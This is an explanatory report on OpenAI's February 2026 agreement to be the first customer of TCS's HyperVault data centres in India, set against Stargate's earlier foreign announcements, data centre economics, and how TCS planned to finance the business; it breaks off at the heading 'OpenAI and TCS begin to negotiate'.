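# The OpenAI–TCS data centre agreement in India and Stargate's expansion outside the United States

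## What Stargate is and how data centre capacity is bought

In February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of the Indian IT services company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). The agreement starts with 100 megawatts of capacity in India and could grow to 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). OpenAI (2026) presented it as part of a "global Stargate initiative", although Stargate had begun a year earlier as a plan for the United States alone.

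### Stargate in January 2025

OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate on 21 January 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and would begin spending the first $100 billion immediately. The initial equity came from SoftBank, OpenAI, the American software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, a technology investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for finance and OpenAI for operations, with SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, as chairman. Building had already started in Texas, and the partners were looking at sites elsewhere in the country. They justified the expense by citing American jobs, American leadership in AI, and the security of the United States and its allies, and they proposed no site abroad.

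The written announcement gives no figure for electrical power, although people now usually describe Stargate as a 10-gigawatt plan. Six months later, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) gives that figure, describing the company's January commitment as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States. A joint release by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, which SoftBank (2025) published that September, repeats both figures and puts planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts, all in the United States.

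By July OpenAI was also using the name more broadly. It called Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included its data centre deals with Oracle, SoftBank and the cloud company CoreWeave. The name therefore doesn't reliably show who owns a site or who paid for it, but OpenAI expects to use computing power at all Stargate sites.

### The layers of a data centre and who pays for them

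An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that create AI models (training) or run finished models to answer users (inference). Dividing it into four layers is useful because a different company can pay for each.

The lowest layer is land with electricity, which the developer can get from the grid, a power plant on the site, or both. The plan for Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, was to start with gas turbines beside the buildings and add grid power later, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from the research group Epoch AI.

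AI sites differ most from older data centres in the building and its cooling. The chips sit in cabinets called racks. An ordinary rack uses around 10 kilowatts, while a standard Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on, uses more than 100. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so pumps push a liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and large chillers outside release the heat into the air.

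The next layer is the chips, the servers that hold them and the network that connects them. The top layer is the models, which OpenAI develops itself. It earns its money from the people and companies that use the models, whoever owns the layers underneath.

The chips in a data centre cost more than everything else combined. For American sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, and labour. Per gigawatt of all the power a site draws, including cooling, the total is about $30 billion. Stargate's original terms work out at $50 billion per gigawatt, enough to cover both the chips and the buildings.

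TCS's figures are much lower than that. In an October 2025 investor call (transcript in TCS, 2025), its finance chief, Samir Seksaria, confirmed a cost of $6 billion to $7 billion for a full gigawatt. Cheap Indian construction may explain a little of the difference, but most of it arises because TCS planned to build only "passive" data centres, meaning the shell, the power equipment and the cooling. The chips make up the "active" layer, and Outlook Business' *TCS Announces 1-GW Data Centre Plan with $6.5 billion Investment* reports that, according to the chief executive, clients would take care of computing and storage. At TCS's rate, 100 megawatts of passive data centre costs $600 million to $700 million. Chips to fill it would cost $2 billion to $3 billion at Epoch AI's American prices, depending on whether the 100 megawatts includes the power for cooling. The chips therefore cost at least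 about three times as much as the passive data centre, so an investment figure is hard to interpret without knowing which layers it covers.

The Abilene site exists because of OpenAI, but OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips. Several other companies split the cost. TechSpot reports that the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl raised $15 billion in debt and equity for the buildings, including a $9.6 billion loan from JPMorgan. Oracle committed about $40 billion for the chips. It would lease the computing power to OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report that the technology writer Siegler quotes.

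### Owning, leasing and renting

A company that wants computing power can own the whole site, lease a building and install its own chips, or rent computing power that somebody else has already set up.

Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, own much of their data centre capacity. Epoch AI estimates that such a site with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase costs spread over the life of each part. The annual cost depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. It is about $7 billion if they last seven years and about $13 billion if they last three. An owner has full control of the site but also takes the loss if newer chips make the old ones uneconomic.

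OpenAI has mostly used sites owned by others. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data center* (Collins, 2026) describes what looks like a move towards paying for its own, in the US state of Georgia. Spending $30 billion on 3.2 gigawatts works out at a little over $9 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch AI estimates that the chips alone cost well above that. The sum probably covers land, power and buildings, with the hardware to be paid for separately.

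In a lease, the landlord provides a building with power and cooling, and the tenant brings the computers. The industry calls this co-location, and it is the business TCS set out to enter. Deepesh Nanda, who spoke for TCS on technical matters during the investor call, expected income from rent plus a margin on the electricity, with network charges passed on to the tenant. This split suits a cautious investor because chips date much faster than the building's equipment, which Nanda expected to run for 15 years or more before a major overhaul. Seksaria gave the need to keep renewing technology as one reason for TCS not to provide the computers, but said it might also supply chips under a separate agreement with an anchor customer.

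An anchor customer is the first large tenant. Landlords need one because they borrow heavily, and lenders want to see a long contract with a tenant who will pay. TCS planned to fund HyperVault with debt and with equity from itself and the investment firm TPG. Nanda told investors that TCS would not put up any building without a committed tenant.

Lenders also worry about whether the tenant will still be paying in year fifteen. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a deal in Ohio in which the landlord wanted more security than OpenAI's own promise to pay. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate. SB Energy also plans to build a $33 billion power plant for the campus. Nvidia, which will supply the chips, is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts and has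 reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant moves in.

Either the developer or the prospective tenant can withdraw before the tenant signs. In March 2026, Microsoft became the developer Crusoe's customer for two planned buildings and a power plant next to OpenAI's campus at Abilene, after OpenAI had declined to pursue them (Fortune, 2026).

Renting finished computing power requires the least from the customer at the start. A cloud company buys the chips, installs them and sells access to them under contract. The seller may be a hyperscaler or a "neocloud", a newer company such as CoreWeave or Nscale that rents out computing power built mainly for AI. OpenAI rents computing power at Abilene, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists another Stargate site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

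Renting capacity seems to cost more than owning it. The joint release of September 2025 values OpenAI's agreement with Oracle at more than $300 billion over five years, for up to 4.5 gigawatts. Even if all of that capacity had run from the first day, which it could not, OpenAI would be paying about $13 billion per gigawatt a year, against the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates for an owner. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may not measure power in the same way and the $300 billion may include more than rent. Still, one would expect some premium, because Oracle has to make a profit and holds the chips while they lose value.

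### From megawatts to chips

All these deals give size as electrical power, which doesn't directly show how much computing a site can do. They use power because it is the hardest thing to obtain in large amounts and the biggest factor in where companies can build. A developer also knows the size of the grid connection years before anyone knows which chips the site will use, and the same connection will serve the chips that replace them. One gigawatt is roughly the electricity use of a million American homes.

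Turning megawatts into chips takes one division, provided some site has published both numbers. Stargate's planned site in Norway did. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* gives 230 megawatts of capacity and a target of 100,000 Nvidia GPUs:

230,000 kilowatts ÷ 100,000 GPUs = 2.3 kilowatts per GPU

Epoch AI estimates that a site needs 2.44 times the power its GPUs draw, so only about 0.9 of the 2.3 kilowatts reaches the GPU itself. In that estimate, the other parts of the servers multiply the GPUs' draw by 1.53, networking and other computing equipment multiply the result by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4.

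At 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, 100 megawatts can run about 43,000 GPUs and 1 gigawatt about 435,000. Newer chips draw more power, so a building that opens later would run fewer of them. Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts for about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips already comes to 3 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate 100 megawatts can run only about 33,000. TCS was designing for racks that average 240 kilowatts, more than twice the minimum for the Nvidia rack described above, which suggests that it expected power per chip to keep rising. Fewer chips need not mean less computing, since each new generation also does more work. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the peak performance of an older Nvidia chip, the H100.

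These numbers are also uncertain because "capacity" can mean the power of the whole site or only the power available to the computers, and the first is typically about 1.3 times the second. OpenAI did not specify which it meant in either the Norwegian or the Indian announcement. The 43,000 figure is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The Indian agreement begins with 100 megawatts, which is 1% of Stargate's original 10-gigawatt plan, and the full gigawatt would be 10%. The Abilene site, at 1.2 gigawatts, is twelve times the size of the first Indian phase.

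## Stargate's first foreign sites, May 2025 to January 2026

OpenAI opened Stargate to other countries on 7 May 2025, less than four months after announcing it as an American programme. By the end of the year it had announced arrangements in the United Arab Emirates, Norway, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Korea, Argentina and Australia. The largest was a 1-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, and the smallest was a German cloud service with 4,000 GPUs. OpenAI gave five of the seven the Stargate name.

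### OpenAI for Countries

Most of these arrangements came under OpenAI for Countries, a scheme for arranging data centres and AI services with foreign governments and companies. OpenAI (2025) introduced it as "a new initiative within the Stargate project" and said that many countries wanted "their own Stargates". OpenAI would help a partner country build data centres inside its borders so that the country's data could stay there. It would adapt ChatGPT to the local language and culture for use in health care, education and public services. It would also invest in a national start-up fund alongside local investors. OpenAI wanted 10 such projects in a first phase and promised to coordinate them with the US government.

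In return, partner countries would invest in "expanding the global Stargate Project", which does not specify where the money would go. *Our Approach to Security*, an OpenAI policy paper from the same month, mentioned commitments from partner nations to invest in Stargate "here in the U.S." A government might therefore help pay for data centres both at home and in America. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to expand. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) described growth abroad as one key to making the company's huge investments pay off.

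OpenAI publicly justified the scheme on political grounds, saying it wanted to spread "democratic AI", meaning AI that protects long-standing democratic principles. These included people's freedom to choose how they direct AI, a free market, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. In a June policy paper, OpenAI (2025) wrote that America was competing with a China "advancing its autocratic version of AI". The argument seems to be that countries will build AI infrastructure anyway, that they will choose between American and Chinese technology, and that American technology brings democratic safeguards.

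That last step is weak because American chips and models do not by themselves stop a host government from using AI to amass control. Only conditions on use could do that, and the May announcement sets none for how a partner country governs itself. The security paper does give OpenAI some leverage, since nobody may access OpenAI's models or information systems without its approval. OpenAI also reviews the risks of each new model before deployment, because some models may be too risky for some locations. These rules also limit how much sovereignty a country gains, because OpenAI would decide which models run on the computers, even though the computers and data would be inside the country's borders.

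### The United Arab Emirates

On 22 May 2025 OpenAI announced its first foreign Stargate partnership, Stargate UAE, with the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and the American network equipment maker Cisco. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. His role is hard to reconcile with a definition of democratic AI that includes keeping governments from using AI to amass control. The partnership makes more sense if "democratic" refers to the origin of the technology, and OpenAI's security paper does refer to promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI".

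OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt cluster whose first 200 megawatts are expected to start running in 2026. According to the partners' joint release, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 will build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia will supply its GB300 systems. The cluster would be part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus powered by nuclear, solar and gas.

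The site was meant to serve the region as well as the UAE. The joint release stresses low-latency inference, and OpenAI calculated that the site could serve users within 2,000 miles, where up to half the world's population lives. The UAE would also become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide".

The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States, though OpenAI did not say how much. These terms follow the exchange that OpenAI for Countries proposed, a data centre abroad in return for foreign investment in American ones. None of the six later announcements includes this exchange.

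Cisco (2025) disclosed that the six companies had signed a memorandum of understanding, which records the parties' intentions but usually doesn't oblige them to proceed. It described 1 gigawatt as a "target capacity". IEEE ComSoc reported that G42 would pay for the buildings, but that the partners had not finalised anything beyond the first 200 megawatts.

### Norway and the United Kingdom

OpenAI's next two sites both depended on Nscale, a young British neocloud. Stargate Norway, announced on 31 July 2025, was planned for a site near Narvik with 230 megawatts of capacity and 100,000 GPUs, which the partners hoped to install by the end of 2026. They also hoped to add 290 megawatts, for a total of 520. Nscale would design and build the site, and a 50/50 joint venture between Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker would own it.

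The area has plenty of hydropower, little local demand and few power lines to export the surplus, so electricity is cheap. The partners intended the site for "sovereign" European AI, which runs on European soil under European rules. Norwegian start-ups and researchers would get priority access, and users elsewhere in northern Europe could buy the remaining capacity.

Nscale (2025) reported that it and Aker had committed about $1 billion to an initial phase of 20 megawatts, less than a tenth of the 230 megawatts announced. That works out at $50 billion per gigawatt, the same rate as Stargate's original plan, so it presumably includes chips. Capacity would grow beyond 20 megawatts "as customer contracts are secured".

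OpenAI had not signed such a contract, as far as the announcement shows. It wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", with an option to take more later. An offtaker agrees to buy what a plant produces, in this case computing power, but OpenAI's statement did not commit it to buying any.

Seven weeks later, Aker (2025) told the Oslo stock exchange that Microsoft had signed a "binding five-year customer agreement" with the same venture, worth about $6.2 billion, for computing power in Narvik, with deliveries from 2026. Aker expected cash from the agreement to help pay for construction. When the partners completed the joint venture that October, Aker (2025) described it as "anchored by" the Microsoft contract and listed OpenAI's Stargate Norway alongside.

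OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025. *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) describes a partnership in which Nscale provides capacity at several sites, including Cobalt Park in north-east England, and Nvidia provides the chips. OpenAI said it would explore buying capacity on up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, possibly rising to 31,000 later. It wanted the capacity for work "where jurisdiction matters", such as public services, finance, research and national security. The purpose was narrower than in Abu Dhabi, because users who don't need their data to stay in Britain could be served from anywhere.

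On the same day, Nscale (2025) announced that it and Microsoft had "entered a commitment" for a separate site at Loughton, near London, with 23,040 GPUs and 50 megawatts of power. Nobody gave a power figure for Stargate UK, but if it used as much power per GPU as Loughton, about 2.2 kilowatts, OpenAI's first 8,000 GPUs would need about 17 megawatts and all 31,000 about 67.

Nscale advertised an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain. The total adds up only if it includes the largest number that OpenAI might ever take:

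23,040 for Microsoft + 31,000 for OpenAI + 4,600 for an Nvidia cloud service = 58,640

More than half of the advertised commitment was therefore capacity that OpenAI had said it would explore.

### Germany, South Korea, Argentina and Australia

OpenAI for Germany, announced on 24 September 2025, was mainly a way to sell AI to the public sector. OpenAI would supply the models, and the German software company SAP would offer them to civil servants and researchers through its subsidiary Delos Cloud, which runs on Microsoft's technology (OpenAI, 2025). SAP planned to expand Delos Cloud's infrastructure to 4,000 GPUs and launch the service in 2026. OpenAI announced no plan to take computing power for itself, and the project did not use the Stargate name.

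A week later, on 1 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that the Korean groups Samsung and SK were joining Stargate, largely as makers of memory chips. They planned to increase production towards 900,000 wafers a month of DRAM, the working memory that AI chips need in large amounts. SK Group (2025) said this was more than double the industry's capacity for the high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips. The memory chips would go into Stargate data centres around the world, so they probably mattered more to OpenAI than the small data centres planned in Korea.

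A presidential aide told reporters that OpenAI would build a 20-megawatt site with Samsung in Pohang, in the south-east, and another of the same size with SK in South Jeolla, in the south-west. *OpenAI to build 2 data centers in South Korea* (Son, 2025) reports that the government had persuaded OpenAI to choose places far from Seoul because it wanted AI investment to spread across the country. OpenAI described the plans more cautiously. It had signed a memorandum with the science ministry to "evaluate opportunities", a partnership with SK Telecom to "explore" one data centre, and an agreement with three Samsung companies to "assess" others. Samsung (2025) called its document a letter of intent, which also states a plan without a firm obligation to carry it out. Two Samsung companies would also study data centres that float at sea.

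Reuters' *OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom set to start building data centres* (2026) reported that, according to the South Korean government, OpenAI intended to form joint ventures with the Korean companies. These would make OpenAI part-owner of the sites, whereas in most of the other countries it was only a possible customer. The terms were still open in February 2026, when the science minister told parliament that construction would begin in March. SK Telecom said it was still in talks, and The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK* quoted an OpenAI official as saying that the groundbreaking was "in the discussion stage".

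The gap between the announced project and OpenAI's stated role was widest in Argentina. Reuters' *OpenAI, Sur Energy weigh $25 billion Argentina data center project* reported that in October 2025 the government announced a data centre of up to 500 megawatts costing up to $25 billion. OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025) includes neither figure. It describes a letter of intent "to explore" a large project, which a local company, Sur Energy, would develop with a consortium it had yet to form. OpenAI welcomed "the potential opportunity to become an offtaker", which is even vaguer than its wording in Norway.

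OpenAI would invest nothing and would buy computing power only once the site existed, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025). The newspaper also noted that Sur Energy had little public record and that the government had given no exact location or start date. Without a location, the $25 billion figure can only have been a rough estimate.

In December 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with NEXTDC, an established, listed data centre company, to plan and develop an AI campus at NEXTDC's S7 site in western Sydney (OpenAI, 2025). The campus would serve sensitive work for government, companies and researchers. OpenAI said it "intends to be an initial offtaker", with an option to expand. This wording was stronger than OpenAI had used in Norway or Argentina, but it still expressed only an intention. NEXTDC expected to deliver the first phase in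 the second half of 2027, subject to approvals (NEXTDC, 2025).

Neither company gave a capacity in its statement, and press reports differ. w.media's *OpenAI and NextDC unveil AUD 7bn plan for sovereign AI campus* (2025) gives 650 megawatts, while Reuters' *Australia’s NEXTDC Inks MoU With OpenAI to Develop AI Infrastructure in Sydney* (2025) gives up to 550. Both figures are for the whole campus, so they don't show how much of it OpenAI wanted.

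### What OpenAI had promised to buy

| Country and date | Announced capacity | Builder or owner | OpenAI's role | Form of OpenAI's agreement | Promised date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, May 2025 | 200 MW, then 1 GW | G42 builds | Operator, with Oracle | Memorandum of understanding | First 200 MW in 2026 |
| Norway, July 2025 | 230 MW, perhaps 520 MW later | Nscale builds, Nscale and Aker own | Possible first customer | No contract announced | 100,000 GPUs by end of 2026 |
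| UK, September 2025 | Up to 8,000 GPUs, perhaps 31,000 later | Nscale provides | Possible customer | No contract announced | First GPUs in early 2026 |
| Germany, September 2025 | 4,000 GPUs | SAP | Supplier of models | Partnership, legal form not given | Launch in 2026 |
| South Korea, October 2025 | Two sites of 20 MW | Planned joint ventures | Part-owner and user | Memoranda and letter of intent | None in October |
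| Argentina, October 2025 | Up to 500 MW | Sur Energy and partners | Possible customer | Letter of intent | None |
| Australia, December 2025 | 550 or 650 MW for the whole campus | NEXTDC | Intended first customer | Memorandum of understanding | First phase in late 2027 |

In the seven announcements, OpenAI reported no binding promise to take or pay for a stated amount of capacity. At full size, the five Stargate projects would total about 2.1 gigawatts, a fifth of the American plan, assuming the Loughton rate for Britain. The announced money covered far less capacity. G42 was to fund the buildings in Abu Dhabi, and Nscale and Aker had committed their $1 billion to 20 megawatts in Norway.

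A customer has ordinary reasons to begin this way, since the developer may still need permits, a grid connection and chips, and it would be unwise to promise payment before those are in place. But the partners benefited from OpenAI's name immediately. NEXTDC's shares rose by as much as 10.9% on the day it announced its memorandum, Reuters reported, and Nscale could add 31,000 GPUs to its British total. OpenAI remained free to leave, and in 2026 it paused its British project and withdrew from the Norwegian one.

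### How the name widened

In January 2025 Stargate was "a new company" that would build infrastructure for OpenAI "in the United States". The May announcement of OpenAI for Countries still described it as an investment in American infrastructure, but also mentioned a "global Stargate Project". Two weeks later, the UAE announcement called Stargate "OpenAI's AI infrastructure platform", meant to build computing capacity "around the world". Stargate had gone from a company with four investors to a brand that OpenAI could use for sites in which those investors might have no part.

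OpenAI's description of Stargate did not change consistently as the project expanded abroad. On 22 July, OpenAI called Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and included "international investments in U.S. infrastructure". This description covered foreign investment but not foreign sites, although OpenAI had announced the one in Abu Dhabi two months before. Nine days later, it described Stargate in almost the same words when it introduced the site in Norway. By October, Stargate also included Korean memory factories, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "our global Stargate initiative", a phrase OpenAI later used for India.

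Stargate and OpenAI for Countries never fully overlapped. Two months after bringing South Korea into Stargate, OpenAI called its Australian plan the first OpenAI for Countries programme in the Asia-Pacific region. It evidently didn't count the Korean agreements as part of OpenAI for Countries, and it didn't call the Australian campus a Stargate site.

OpenAI extended the Stargate name to foreign sites but did not count them towards its $500 billion target. In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) counted more than $400 billion towards the target, which it had set in January, all of it from American sites and projects. It left out Abu Dhabi, Narvik and Britain. Three weeks later, however, the Buenos Aires Times described Stargate as $500 billion of "global investments" in a worldwide network of data centres.

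## OpenAI and Tata in India before the agreement, 2025

OpenAI announced projects in seven countries in 2025, but India was not one of them, although only the United States had more ChatGPT users. OpenAI spent much of the year looking for an Indian partner. TCS is part of the Tata Group, one of India's largest conglomerates. It decided to enter the data centre business only in October and would not start building without a tenant.

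### Many users, little revenue

OpenAI announced its first Indian office, in New Delhi, on 22 August 2025. It had already set up an Indian legal entity and begun hiring. Shinde, in *OpenAI to launch first India office in Delhi this year*, reports that weekly users in India had more than quadrupled in a year and that the country had more students on ChatGPT than any other. By February 2026, OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly users there.

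These users brought in little money relative to their number. 9to5Mac's *Appfigures* (2025) gives India 13.7% of all downloads of the ChatGPT app since its launch and the United States 10.3%, but Americans accounted for nearly 40% of the app's revenue.

In August, OpenAI tried to turn more of its Indian users into subscribers by introducing ChatGPT Go at ₹399 a month (less than $5), when the next plan up cost ₹1,999 (Business Standard). Paid subscriptions in India more than doubled after the launch, according to OpenAI figures in Storyboard18 (2025). From 4 November, OpenAI offered new users a free year of Go (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users*, 2025).

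Cheap subscriptions alone could hardly pay for an Indian data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs its owner $8.5 billion a year. At that rate, 100 megawatts would cost about $850 million a year. A Go subscriber pays less than $60 a year, so OpenAI would need more than 14 million of them paying full price to cover it. The estimate uses American costs, and OpenAI has since begun earning from users who pay nothing, by showing advertisements in ChatGPT in India from August 2026 (Outlook Business' *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT ads in India, its second largest market*). Still, business and government customers, who pay more and care where their data goes, were probably the better commercial reason for a local site.

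### Storing data in India and processing it there

OpenAI could already store such customers' data in India. In May 2025, it offered this to companies, educational institutions and developers (*Introducing data residency in Asia*, 2025), but only for data "at rest", meaning saved files and conversations. The GPU that processed a ChatGPT question from someone in Mumbai could still be in another country.

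OpenAI sells a second guarantee, "inference residency", under which GPUs in the customer's own region do this work. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed it for the United States, Europe and the UAE, but not for India. GPUs in an Indian data centre would let OpenAI offer it there. Logins and request routing may still happen abroad under the guarantee, and it does not cover Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. That exclusion matters in India, where Plus and Pro subscribers use Codex about three times as much as the global median, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*.

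The Indian government also wanted OpenAI to spend money in the country. An official told The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, that OpenAI should invest "at least a few billions" of Stargate's $500 billion in India, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI in talks with Indian data centre firms and Reliance* (2025). The government had also asked OpenAI to keep Indian data in the country.

### The search for a site

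Press reports of a possible Indian site began on 22 March 2025, before OpenAI had announced any Stargate project abroad. *OpenAI, Meta in talks with Reliance for AI partnerships, The Information reports* (Dey and Shah, 2025) describes talks with Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani's energy and telecoms conglomerate. Reliance had discussed running OpenAI's models in a 3-gigawatt data centre it planned at Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat. Its telecoms company, Jio, might also distribute ChatGPT.

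On 1 September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was looking for local partners to set up a data centre of at least 1 gigawatt in India (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plans India Data Center in Major Stargate Expansion* (2025)). The location and timetable were unclear. Altman might announce the project on a visit to India that month, according to the fuller text in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Plans India Data Center in Major Stargate Expansion*. The timing was awkward because the United States had just imposed a 50% tariff on Indian goods.

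On 9 September, Storyboard18 relayed a report that OpenAI was also in preliminary talks with four Indian data centre companies, Sify Technologies, Yotta Data Services, E2E Networks and CtrlS Datacenters. They had discussed how much capacity each company had, where it was and how much power was available. That autumn, TCS estimated the total capacity of India's data centres at 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts, so none of the four could have rented out a gigawatt of existing capacity, and somebody would have to build OpenAI's site from scratch.

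All these reports relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not confirm them. It announced no Indian site until the following February.

### Why TCS went into data centres

On 9 October 2025, the TCS board approved a subsidiary, later named HyperVault, to build up to 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity in India. TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, told analysts that the full gigawatt would take five to seven years and that each 150 megawatts would cost about $1 billion (*Earnings Conference Call*, 2025). At that rate, the full gigawatt would cost about $6.7 billion, which the press usually reported as "up to $7 billion".

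TCS planned to spend the money in phases, each adding 100 to 200 megawatts of capacity. On TCS's investor call on 31 October, Nanda estimated that each phase would take 18 months to build once land was available. The company was still looking at land around five cities, including Mumbai and Hyderabad. Seksaria expected the first revenue around the 2027–28 financial year.

This was an unusual step for TCS, an IT services company that had almost 600,000 employees and needed little equipment. But its old business had nearly stopped growing. Revenue outside India rose by only about 0.7% in the year to March 2025, after adjusting for exchange rates, and Mint's *TCS announces monster AI pivot amid muted Q2 outing* (2025) puts total revenue for the following six months at 1.9% below a year earlier. TCS was also dismissing about 2% of its staff, mostly in middle and senior jobs. It had $6.3 billion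 in invested funds, and Seksaria said critics attacked the company "for spending the money or not spending the money".

Krithivasan mainly argued that India would run short of data centres. He put existing capacity at 1.2 gigawatts and said demand could grow almost tenfold in five to six years, while companies had committed to only 5 or 6 gigawatts. Even if all of that was in addition to existing capacity, about 5 gigawatts of demand would remain for TCS and others to meet.

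That shortage depends heavily on the forecast. The property consultancy Colliers expected Indian capacity to reach only 4.5 gigawatts by 2030, according to Business Recorder's *TCS’s $7bn India data centre bet raises questions over returns, fit* (2025), which is less than Krithivasan said companies had already committed to. Colliers was forecasting supply, not demand, but such a low figure suggests that developers would finish some projects late or that customers would not need them all.

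Long leases also appealed to TCS because they would provide steady income while its IT clients were limiting optional spending. The company hoped that owning the buildings would help it sell services to the tenants. Mangesh Sathe, its chief strategy officer, suggested that TCS could install the tenants' chips and help them find Indian customers.

### What investors and analysts said against it

TCS shares fell by as much as 1.5% the day after the announcement. The most common complaint was about return on equity, a company's annual profit as a share of the money its shareholders have in the business. TCS's return was 51% because it needed so little capital. Analysts at the brokerage BOBCaps called the plan "negatively surprising" and estimated that data centres would earn a return in the teens, Business Recorder reported.

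Seksaria accepted that the new business would have a low return on equity, but said each phase should earn a return in the mid to high teens on its total cost, comfortably more than TCS's cost of capital. A project that earns 16% lowers the average return of a company used to 51%, but still makes its shareholders richer if the capital costs less than 16%, so the lower return on equity is a poor reason to reject the plan. It matters more whether the data centres would earn 16%, and in October 2025 TCS had no signed lease to support that.

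BOBCaps also worried that the spending would leave less cash for shareholders. Seksaria said TCS would keep paying out 80% to 100% of its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it. Because TCS subtracts its investments first, as he explained, higher spending could reduce the payout even if the percentage stayed the same.

Jefferies, an American investment bank, doubted that data centres would help the rest of TCS much or change its growth. Motilal Oswal's *TCS' Rs 50,000 cr AI data centre bet* (2025) gives an estimate of 0.6% extra revenue growth a year by the 2031 financial year. On TCS's annual revenue of about $30 billion, that is roughly $180 million more each year. HDFC Securities, however, thought the investment fitted the company's AI strategy, according to Malvania's *TCS AI data centre play divides analysts sharply* (2025).

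Kawaljeet Saluja of Kotak Securities, who hosted the October investor call, also questioned whether a data centre lease would lead to other sales, because the people at a cloud company who rent data centres are not the people who buy IT services. Sathe answered that senior leaders on both sides were making the connection.

### How TCS planned to pay for HyperVault

On 20 November, TCS brought in TPG to invest alongside it in HyperVault. Together they would invest up to ₹18,000 crore (180 billion rupees, or about $2 billion) over the next few years (TCS (2025)). TPG would provide up to ₹8,820 crore (about $1 billion), or 49% of the total, and TCS would provide the other ₹9,180 crore, or 51%. Motilal Oswal's *TCS-TPG data centre deal met with cautious optimism* (2025) reports that TCS would keep control of the board.

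TPG's final stake could be between 27.5% and 49%. If both companies pay the same price for their shares, a 27.5% stake in a ₹18,000 crore investment would cost TPG ₹4,950 crore. It therefore seems that TPG could invest less than its maximum and TCS could invest more. TCS did not explain what would decide the final stake, and the deal still needed official approvals.

TCS could have afforded the whole ₹18,000 crore, which was about a third of its invested funds. It said it wanted a partner to reduce its own spending and improve returns for shareholders, which partly answers the analysts. TPG also had experience in property and green energy. However, a partner does not remove the risk of borrowing, because a company that controls a subsidiary normally has to include all of the subsidiary's debt in its own accounts.

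Debt would pay for the rest of HyperVault. Seksaria would not give the share, saying only that it would be typical for data centres, but the published figures allow an estimate:

$6 billion to $7 billion total cost − $2 billion from TCS and TPG = $4 billion to $5 billion, or 67% to 71% of the cost

The true share could be lower if HyperVault uses rent from its first buildings to pay for later ones. It could be higher because the cost excludes interest during construction and the ₹18,000 crore is a maximum.

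Borrowing this much raises the owners' return when a building is full but increases their risk if it is not. Suppose HyperVault spends $600 million on a 100-megawatt building and borrows $400 million of it at an illustrative 10% interest. If the building earns 16% of its cost, or $96 million a year, the owners keep $56 million after paying $40 million in interest, a 28% return on their own $200 million. If half the building is empty and it earns $48 million, they keep $8 million, or 4%. These figures ignore tax, wear and repayment of the loan principal, so the owners would earn less than this, and HyperVault would struggle to repay the loan if the building were half empty.

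Lenders had particular reason to want a tenant for HyperVault before construction. Nanda estimated that AI made up only 2% to 4% of the load in Indian data centres, or 30 to 60 megawatts if total capacity was 1.5 gigawatts. A single 100-megawatt phase would exceed that. Ordinary tenants, whose racks use far less power, would have little use for HyperVault's expensive liquid cooling, so replacing an AI company that left could take years.

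Such a promise was harder to get early because, as Saluja pointed out, hyperscalers in India often choose a location but sign a firm contract only once the developer has all its approvals. HyperVault therefore had to spend time and some money on a site before it could be sure of a customer. On 31 October, Nanda reported only "active interest" from possible tenants.

### OpenAI and TCS begin to negotiate

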